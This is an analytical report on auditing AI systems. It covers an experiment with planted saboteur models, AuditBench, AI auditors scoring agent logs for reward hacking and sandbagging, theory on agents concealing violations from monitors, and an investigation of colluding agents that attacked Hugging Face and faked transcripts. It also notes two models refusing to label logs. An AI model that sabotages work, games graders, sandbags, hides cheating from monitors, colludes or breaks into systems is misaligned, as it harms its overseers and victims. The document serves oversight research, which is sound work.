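*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how much the human reader at the end of the process contributes. The researchers prepared five versions of a Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but had not been trained to hide it. The other two were benign.

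An internal version of Petri audited all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

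Working alone, the auditing agent identified only one saboteur, the model that had learned the most blatant sabotage. That model stood out from the benign models in both the agent's summary report and its average scores. The other two saboteurs did not stand out in either.

Yet the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes and scores for individual transcripts. In one transcript, a saboteur that the summary missed refused an employee's unauthorised order, as it should have, but its private reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

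This evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. If 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 0.20 and clear sabotage raises 20 of them to 0.90, the average rises to only 0.207. All five models, including the benign ones, also misbehaved erratically in many other conversations, so a small rise would have been easy to overlook.

Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by going through the highest-scoring transcripts. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. He had to rely on the ranking because going through all 2,100 transcripts in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each.

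Bowman differed from the machine mostly in looking at the worst cases instead of the average, not in spotting sabotage it had missed. Software could be made to do this too, for instance by putting the 20 worst transcripts at the top of every report. He also had to decide what the worst cases meant, which would be harder to automate. For example, one of the benign models, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more examples of clear sabotage by that model, could not substantiate any, and kept his estimate below 50%.

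Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits still require a human in the loop. They are right about these five models, audited with that version of the agent. But they also report that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than the benign models in the test. The experiment shows that this summary needed a human check, but it doesn't show that every automated audit will, because nobody tried an agent with a better way of summarising.

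Bowman was in the loop for the verdict on each model, and unlike the students in the shopping-assistant experiment, he changed the result. He could do so because he had the evidence and it was easy to recognise once he opened it. A model that deliberately worked a little worse than it could, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, might leave no damning transcript. Reading the worst transcripts would then not help much. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their current agents do effectively.

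### Which tools help an auditing agent

The sabotage test had five models and one human reader, so it could not compare many ways of auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, and the researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. One behaviour is to give only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everybody else normally. Another is to argue subtly against regulating AI. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit their behaviour when asked.

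A new investigator agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 audits in total. It kept a log of its observations and finished each audit with up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if a judge model classified any guess as a match.

| Tool | How it works | How much it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The agent talks to the target | About 37% success; the baseline |
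| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes messages that a user might send, from many prompts prepared by another model | Over 50% success |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues plain text outside the chat format, again from many prepared prompts | Over 50% success |
| Activation oracles | A model describes the target's internal activity in words | The best tool for examining internals; sometimes vague |
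| Sparse autoencoders | Software breaks the target's internal activity into recognisable topics | Limited, with a few striking successes |

Chat was enough to find behaviours that show up in nearly every reply, such as flattery. It often failed when a behaviour needed a trigger. For example, an agent will see the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers only if it claims to work at Anthropic.

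The agent found that trigger through user sampling. The target had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so when the agent asked it to write a user's message, it sometimes wrote one from an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent these messages back to the target, received effusive praise, and worked out the rule.

Activation oracles gave one of the largest gains on a single behaviour. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for finding opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with targets that were easier to audit.

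Agents sometimes failed even when their tools turned up the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They found it by checking, without an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to chat. They followed false leads when a tool's output was noisy, and sometimes they saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. Similarly, in January the saboteurs' transcripts were on file, but the evidence in them did not reach the report. A company that buys an auditing tool because it reveals hidden behaviour in a demonstration should therefore test it with the agent or person who will use it.

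### What planted faults can prove

Tests with planted faults are most informative when the agent fails, because an agent that can't find a planted tendency to argue against regulation would probably also miss a similar one that arose by accident.

Successes are weaker evidence, because real faults may not resemble planted ones. In AuditBench, the same behaviour was much easier to find in models that had learned it from made-up documents describing it than in models that had learned it from example conversations. The method used to stop models confessing also made a large difference. The detection rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the fault. Real faults aren't planted, so nobody knows which of the four versions they would most resemble, if any.

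The red-teamer's seven out of ten also comes from a small sample. Even if the ten behaviours had been chosen at random from all the faults a model might have, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 93% (the 95% confidence interval). The choice was not random, because it included only faults that researchers had thought of.

AuditBench's scoring is generous as well. An agent succeeds even if only one of its ten guesses is correct, whereas a human reviewer would have to investigate all ten without knowing which, if any, was right. Every model in the main test has a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise a model that has none. The sabotage test was better in this respect because it included benign models, but there were only two.

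Comparisons between tools are probably a safer guide to real models than the success rates are. If user sampling beats ordinary chat on many behaviours, planted in several ways, an auditor has good reason to try it on a real model, even though the 50% success rate may not carry over. But the gains were smaller on some of the models trained on conversations, so even the ranking of tools could change with a different kind of fault.

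Planted faults also test only whether an agent recognises a fault in the material it examines. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed some of the relevant material. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It reported three incidents. In August, while putting together files for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident.

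Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This was a useful check, similar to a test with planted faults but using real ones. However, the company already knew about those four incidents, and Claude would not have seen any incident that showed none of the signs the scan looked for.

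### Who decides about a release

Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The results appear in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Because people write the scenarios, they still decide most of what the agent looks for.

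The scores feature prominently in the system cards. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. The card has a section on the audit's possible blind spots and another in which Claude reviews the assessment. This review is hardly independent, though it might catch contradictions or omissions.

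Evidence about Mythos 5.1 also comes from outside the automated audit. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety controls to complete a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester caught it exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the alignment assessment as one of four supports for the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected faults. The other three concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and how Anthropic trained the models in question.

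Anthropic judges a model's risks and decides whether to launch it, with input from outside evaluators on both. It runs most of the tests in-house. The researcher who reads the agent's findings seems to advise on the launch decision rather than make it alone. In the sabotage test, Bowman wrote of the saboteurs that he "would try hard to block broad deployment", which implies that he would have had to persuade somebody.

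No audit score automatically determines that decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each risk and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 scored better on misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5, but Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

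## AI auditors reading agent logs: detection and false alarms

When Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, an AI agent read them. Other companies will probably do the same, because working AI agents write far more than people can read. An AI auditor reads the logs, and a person reviews only the ones it flags. That person can dismiss false alarms but will almost never see a fault the auditor missed, like the pharmacist who read only the 150 flagged chatbot answers. How well this works depends on how many faults the auditor catches, how many harmless logs it wrongly flags, and how common faults are.

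### METR's labelled logs

Measuring an AI auditor's errors requires logs whose faults are already known. In October 2025 the evaluation group METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 logs from AI agents doing software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the logs, confirming that 1,014 were harmless and labelling the other 1,676 as showing behaviours that could distort a test of the agent's abilities. METR presumes that the unreviewed logs are harmless, but expects that 6% of them are not.

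The behaviours that matter most here are reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that grades it. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill.

Most of the reward hacking in MALT happened without anyone asking for it. METR found 103 such examples by searching for suspicious scores and telltale keywords, with help from AI models, and having people check every case. It found no serious sandbagging that way, so it staged some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, or to refuse or stall, without getting caught. The model's private reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed the staging. A second Claude model therefore edited the reasoning, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage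 this task".

AI auditors can fairly easily catch an agent that writes down its wish to sabotage a task. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its AI auditors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging but still detected reward hacking about as well as before, which usually shows in the code. METR also warns that a single log may contain no sign of real sandbagging.

The AI auditors gave each log a score from 0 to 10. METR's staff estimated that they had time to deal with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. With the score threshold set to give that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

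### The re-test with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users, which is closer to what a company would want to monitor than behaviour on benchmarks.

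Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that relies on an AI auditor would need to notice such refusals so that it doesn't mistake unlabeled logs for logs without faults.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, while detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. GPT-5 had also been METR's best auditor overall, so a newer model can't explain the whole rise from 87% to 98%. The two tests may have differed in their details, and with about a hundred real examples of reward hacking, a few more or fewer detections would change the percentage noticeably.

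In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the grading function so every answer would pass. Its reasoning included a plain description of what the edit would do.

The cases GPT-5 missed were subtler, according to OpenTools, but METR had also seen auditors miss obvious ones. In one log, an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster instead slowed the clock used by the scoring program to a thousandth of its real speed. A comment in the code described the trick. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the log a score of 0 and explained that the agent had not tampered with timers. A reviewer who read that explanation without opening the code would have become more confident in a wrong verdict.

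### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

A 5% false-positive rate produces few false alarms in MALT, a dataset with 1,505 staged sandbagging logs and 1,014 confirmed harmless ones. An auditor that catches 78% of the sandbagging logs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones raises about 1,174 true alarms and 51 false ones, so 96% of its flags are right.

METR says the frequencies in MALT are not a meaningful guide to how often agents misbehave, because its staff went looking for bad cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more realistic base rate. Of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, around 2% included a severe case of evading a monitor, and around 2% included a severe case of overstating success. Other faults may be much rarer.

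The table shows what happens to 100,000 logs at different base rates. It is illustrative, and assumes an auditor that catches 98% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of harmless logs.

| Base rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 200 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 40 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 1% | 980 | 20 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |

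The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the logs are harmless in every case, while the number of real faults shrinks. OpenTools gives the re-test's estimate for use at scale as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio fits a base rate of about 3.3% with the error rates in the table, or a base rate of 2% with a false-positive rate of 3%. Either way, it is much more favourable than the ratios in the lower rows.

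Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged log, which is optimistic when some logs run to hundreds of pages, and so reads 48 in an eight-hour day without a break. At a base rate of 1%, she needs 124 working days to review the 5,930 flags, and about eight of the 48 logs she opens each day contain a real fault. At 0.1%, she needs 106 days and finds slightly less than one fault a day. If the company produces 100,000 logs every day, it needs more than a hundred reviewers. A reviewer who has dismissed 47 alarms in a row may also fail to recognise the 48th as real, since people are poor at spotting rare faults.

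She is even less likely to find the faults the auditor missed. At a base rate of 1%, the 20 missed faults are among 94,070 unflagged logs, so she would have to read about 4,700 randomly chosen logs to find one fault.

### Ways to cut the false alarms

The company could raise the threshold, so that the auditor flags only the most suspicious logs. Say this lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% but also lowers detection from 98% to 70%. (These figures are again illustrative.)

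| | Base rate 1%, looser threshold | Base rate 1%, stricter threshold | Base rate 0.1%, looser threshold | Base rate 0.1%, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 980 | 700 | 98 | 70 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 300 | 2 | 30 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 495 | 4,995 | 500 |
| Working days to review | 124 | 25 | 106 | 12 |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the fault is. A company might tolerate missing 300 cases of an agent exaggerating its test results, but not even 30 cases of an agent breaking into other companies' computers. Moving the threshold from 4 to 8 might also barely change which logs are flagged, because METR found that its auditors gave most logs a score of 0 or 10.

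A second AI auditor could reread the flagged logs. At a base rate of 0.1%, if it had the same error rates as the first auditor and its mistakes were unrelated, it would again flag about 96 of the 98 real faults but only 250 of the 4,995 false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a harmless log that looks suspicious to one model probably looks suspicious to another.

Another option is to search only where the fault is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find rare cases in police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand contains a case, the model will produce more false positives than true ones unless it is nearly perfect at ruling out the other reports. Its researchers therefore applied their statistical correction only to a subset of reports in which the cases were about a thousand times as common. An auditor of AI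 agents could begin with logs in which the agent got a surprisingly high score, as METR did. This works only if the subset contains the faults. Anthropic's search for break-ins missed the fourth incident because the log was in a set that nobody had searched.

### Estimating how common a fault is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. One wrong flag can ruin the case against an individual agent, but researchers can subtract the same errors from a total if they know how large they are.

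The flagged share of logs has two parts, the faults that the auditor caught and the harmless logs that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to AI judges, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the example with a 1% base rate, the auditor flags 5.93% of the logs, so the corrected estimate is (5.93 − 5) / (98 − 5) = 0.93 / 93, or 1%. The company gets the right fault rate without finding the 20 missed faults or separating the 4,950 false alarms from the correct flags.

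The company does need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. The next table shows the estimate it would get if the auditor's real rate were 5% but the company assumed a slightly different one.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate when the truth is 1% | Estimate when the truth is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.53% | 0.63% |
| 4.9% | 1.11% | 0.21% |
| 5.0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 5.1% | 0.89% | Below zero |
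| 5.5% | 0.46% | Below zero |

For the rarer fault, an error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to double the estimate or produce an impossible one. Without correction, rare faults look more common than they are. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% overstates a true rate of 0.1% by 90%.

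MALT is too small to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. A rate of 5% measured on 1,014 harmless logs has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. To reduce the margin to 0.1 points, people would have to confirm that around 180,000 logs are harmless. The claim that AI auditors are good at estimating prevalence is therefore well supported for a fault that appears in 20% of logs, where an error of half a percentage point hardly matters, but poorly supported for a fault that appears in 0.1%.

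The company could estimate how common the 1% fault is with less work by having its reviewer read 300 of the 5,930 flagged logs, chosen at random. She would find about 50 real faults in roughly six working days, which implies about 980 among all the flags, give or take 250. Dividing that number by the 98% detection rate accounts for the faults the AI auditor missed. The company need not assume a false positive rate, because the reviewer counts the false positives in her sample. For the 0.1% fault, she would find about six, and could conclude only that the flags contain between about 40 and 220 real faults.

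Both methods depend on the detection rate, which is harder to check. If an auditor catches 80% of staged sandbagging but only 20% of the real kind, the company's estimate will be about a quarter of the true rate. A detection rate as low as 20% is plausible, since *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate, and only independent human checks can put a limit on it.

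*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a low detection rate also makes the correction unstable, because the formula then divides by a small number. With a 5% false positive rate, an error of half a percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by about half a point if the detection rate is 98%, but by 3.3 points if it is 20%.

The correction also assumes that the auditor's error rates are the same on the logs in use as on the logs used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review items. These included pairs written by two humans, but the researchers had measured the judge's errors on a set with no such pairs. They call the assumption plausible but untested. A company makes a stronger assumption if it measures its auditor's error rates on MALT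 and then uses the auditor on customer-service agents.

Comparisons over time are somewhat safer. If the flagged share rises from 5.93% to 6.86%, the true rate has risen by about one percentage point, whether the false-positive rate is 4.5% or 5.5%. This assumes that the false-positive and detection rates have both stayed the same, but the detection rate may have changed if the agents have learned that someone is checking.

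### When checking teaches agents to hide

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model an agent that can break a rule and hide that it did so. It might rewrite its command history, or route a step through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The model makes these assumptions:

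- The agent understands how likely a check is and how its work will be scored, and picks whatever serves its training objective best.
- The company that provides the agent commits in advance to checking at random.
- The company writes the objective, so it can decide how heavily a detected violation counts against the agent.
- Agents differ in how much they gain by breaking the rule.
- Hiding a violation usually costs the agent something, such as time or effort.

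An example with invented numbers shows the main result. The agent loses 20 points if a violation is detected and 2 points for concealing one. A check detects an open violation 90% of the time and a concealed one 30% of the time.

| | Open violation | Concealed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if the company checks 10% of actions | 0.10 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 | 0.10 × 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 2.6 |
| Expected cost if the company checks 20% of actions | 0.20 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6 | 0.20 × 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 3.2 |

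At the lower rate, hiding a violation is not worth the effort, so every agent that gains more than 1.8 points from a violation commits it openly. When the company doubles its checks, agents that gain between 1.8 and 3.2 points stop. Agents that gain more keep committing violations but start hiding them, and the chance of catching one of these agents falls from 9% to 6%.

This would also make the company underestimate how common violations are. If it still assumed that a check detects 90% of violations after the true rate had fallen to 30%, its estimate would be only a third of the number that remained. It might conclude that the extra checks had worked much better than they had.

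Gans and Holden find that rare checks can still deter every agent under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether it will be checked, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. In the example, take an agent that would gain 10 points. To deter it from a concealed violation, the company must check at least

(10 − 2) / (0.3 × penalty)

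of its actions. With a penalty of 20 points, the answer is 133%, so even constant checking fails. With a penalty of 1,000, it is under 3%. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely for 2 points, the 0.3 becomes 0, and no penalty or amount of checking will deter it. The company must then make concealment more expensive, or reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

One way to reduce the gain from cheating is to give agents credit for stopping when a task has no legitimate solution. If stopping on such a task earns nothing and the worst penalty is losing the reward, an agent loses nothing by trying to cheat. Gans and Holden think this helps explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR investigated the attack largely with AI readers.

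The model is a theory of incentives. It does not measure how deployed agents behave, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. The model's weakest assumption is probably that the company controls what the agent cares about. Gans and Holden accept that a penalty written into the objective may not change how the agent ranks its options. If training has only loosely shaped those rankings, raising the penalty from 20 points to 1,000 may have much less effect than the model predicts.

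*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) argues that training alone can also lead an agent to conceal cheating, without any deliberate calculation by the agent. If a company withholds the reward whenever its monitor detects cheating, training makes open cheating rarer but also reinforces whatever cheating the monitor misses. In Hochberg's model, this happens if concealment reduces the reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still earns more than honest work. For example, if a successful task earns 1 point, cheating subtracts 0.05 and concealing it subtracts another 0.1, the monitor would have to detect more than 85% of concealed cheating to make giving up the better choice on an impossible task. Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model every time a monitor caught it cheating. After long training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed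 its intentions in its reasoning.

In Hochberg's version, the false-positive rate matters again. A fine larger than the reward can eliminate concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work, and in one of his examples the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward. An auditor that flags 5% of honest logs and 4% of well-hidden violations would therefore fail to eliminate concealed cheating, however large the fine.

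To find out whether agents have stopped cheating or only started hiding it, Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that was not used in training or in choosing between versions of the model. If the first monitor's flags fall by 80% and the second's by only 20%, much of the cheating probably continues in forms the first monitor misses. The comparison requires good estimates of both monitors' error rates, and an independent monitor that is better at detecting concealed cheating. It also requires logs that the agent could not alter, which a company can ensure by storing them where the agent has no permission to write.

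## The Hugging Face investigation: an audit read mostly by AI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 agents it had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. On July 29, while its own investigation was still under way, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers form an independent view of what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

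The agents had left far more text than three people could read, so Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they are frank about the problems this caused.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board the agents had used, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

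OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures, but if the average transcript had two million tokens, the whole set would come to roughly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 65 working years to read it all. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators put 400 million tokens a minute through Sol, enough to process the same text in under seven minutes.

They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and used roughly $400,000 worth of Sol, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI did not pay them.

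| Audit step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | OpenAI selected and supplied the records; the investigators asked for more, and questioned nine of its researchers |
| Analysing it | Mostly Sol agents, with people reading selected passages |
| Reaching a verdict | The three investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Acting on the verdict | OpenAI |

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions, which left out how well its safeguards had worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also admit that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

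### How the AI read the transcripts

Much of the analysis consisted of sweeps, each of which searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour. A sweep for attempts to deceive humans, for example, went roughly like this:

1. The investigators told Sol what to look for.
2. Sol went through every transcript in stretches and listed the passages that showed the behaviour. It explained each passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
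3. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others. It could send sub-agents to read whole transcripts and answer questions.
4. The analysis agent wrote up how common the behaviour was and described the most striking cases.
5. The investigators read the write-up, opened some of the passages and decided what to report.

The investigators were in the loop for every published finding, but they usually saw a passage only after Sol had selected, rated and explained it. They did read many of the messages themselves, along with some randomly chosen stretches of transcript.

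Samuel Bowman also relied on an AI's ranking when he had to pick out the saboteurs among five Claude models, but he could open a transcript and see what had happened. In the Hugging Face investigation, a single transcript of two million tokens would take about 100 hours to read. A typical message was a string of capital letters and abbreviations that the agents had made up, so it made little sense without the surrounding events.

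Using AI to read the transcripts removed one bottleneck but created a smaller one, which was reading the AI's summaries. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which would take one person about 50 hours to read at three minutes a page. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, and for three of them they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. Two of those sweeps covered how the agents in the transcripts organised themselves, and the third covered how they evaded security checks.

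### The mistakes they caught

Wijk and colleagues disclose several errors that they did not notice for some time. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. In the most worrying error of interpretation, the analysis agent that wrote up the case never clearly stated that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the behaviour, suggested that the first might have made it sound *too* concerning, since the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

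Sol also missed that some of the attacking agents had faked parts of their own transcripts to show commands they had not run. An early sweep for deception did not catch this. The investigators discovered it during follow-up work on their last visit, then ran a new sweep for tampering and found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That sweep missed some cases too, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the faked entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

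Some results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the request. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In another case, the AI could not reliably tell attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to alter the logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. This was sensible because accurate labels for a broad category are more useful than unreliable labels for narrower ones.

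METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, had already found similar weaknesses. AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, and they often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made.

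### When the analyst resembles the suspect

The investigators give three reasons why their reliance on AI limits their findings. The analysis agents may have made more errors that nobody caught. The agents' biases may have influenced the investigators' own impressions, because people who cannot read the evidence rely on the summaries. The agents may also have lied. The investigators noticed no lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

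Sol's part in the incident makes the last two problems worse. About 5% of the attacking agents were instances of Sol, and they had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. An analysis agent running on Sol might also be inclined to help its peers. Wijk and colleagues worry that reading the transcripts could have strengthened this inclination by filling the analysis agent's context with examples of collusion.

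This matters even if the analyst is honest. A model that tends to treat permission from other agents as a good excuse will act on that excuse when attacking and accept it when reviewing. A second copy of the same model will see no error in the write-up, as the case of the malicious code change shows.

A second opinion is worth less when both analysts share a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI analysts each miss 10% of deceptive acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the acts will get past both. But if 8% of the acts fall into a shared blind spot, and each analyst misses another 2% for unrelated reasons, just over 8% will get past both, so the second analyst hardly helps.

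A model from another developer would probably have shared fewer blind spots with the attacking agents, and it would not have been reviewing its own conduct. But OpenAI might have been reluctant to send a competitor its unredacted transcripts. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have analyzed them on OpenAI's own machines, though perhaps less well. Relying on OpenAI's Sol also caused a practical problem, because its safety filters for hacking at first interfered with the analysis. The work could proceed properly only after OpenAI let the investigators use Sol without those filters.

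### What a spot check can prove

The usual safeguard when a machine does the reading is a spot check, in which a person re-examines a sample of its work. How much this proves depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of all the machine's findings is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen findings are all correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the checker finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p* once this probability has fallen to 5% or less, which requires

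*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Findings to check, all of them correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of findings, so checking 59 findings gives nearly the same assurance for 100,000 findings as for 5,000. This makes spot checks attractive for large audits. But if one of the 59 findings is wrong, the checker can say only that the error rate is below about 7.8%. To get back to 5%, she would need a sample of 93 findings with no more than one error.

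The result also measures how many findings are wrong without accounting for how much they matter. Among 5,000 findings, an error rate just under 1% could mean almost 50 mistakes, and one of them might be the answer to the main question.

### A check that worked

The investigators made good use of random sampling to check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent matched only three of those to an author.

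A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six of the 15 authors, so the AI had missed half of those present. By either count, most of the relevant activity was clearly missing from the transcripts. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a more complete set. OpenAI selected this set with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which left much less room for choosing convenient transcripts.

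The investigators then repeated the test on the full set with 100 new messages. This time the AI traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and found the probable author of six more, leaving one unexplained. If those identifications are right, the investigators can be 95% confident that agents outside their set wrote less than about 4.7% of the messages. Their conclusion that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity is slightly stronger than this sample supports. They also estimate that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps.

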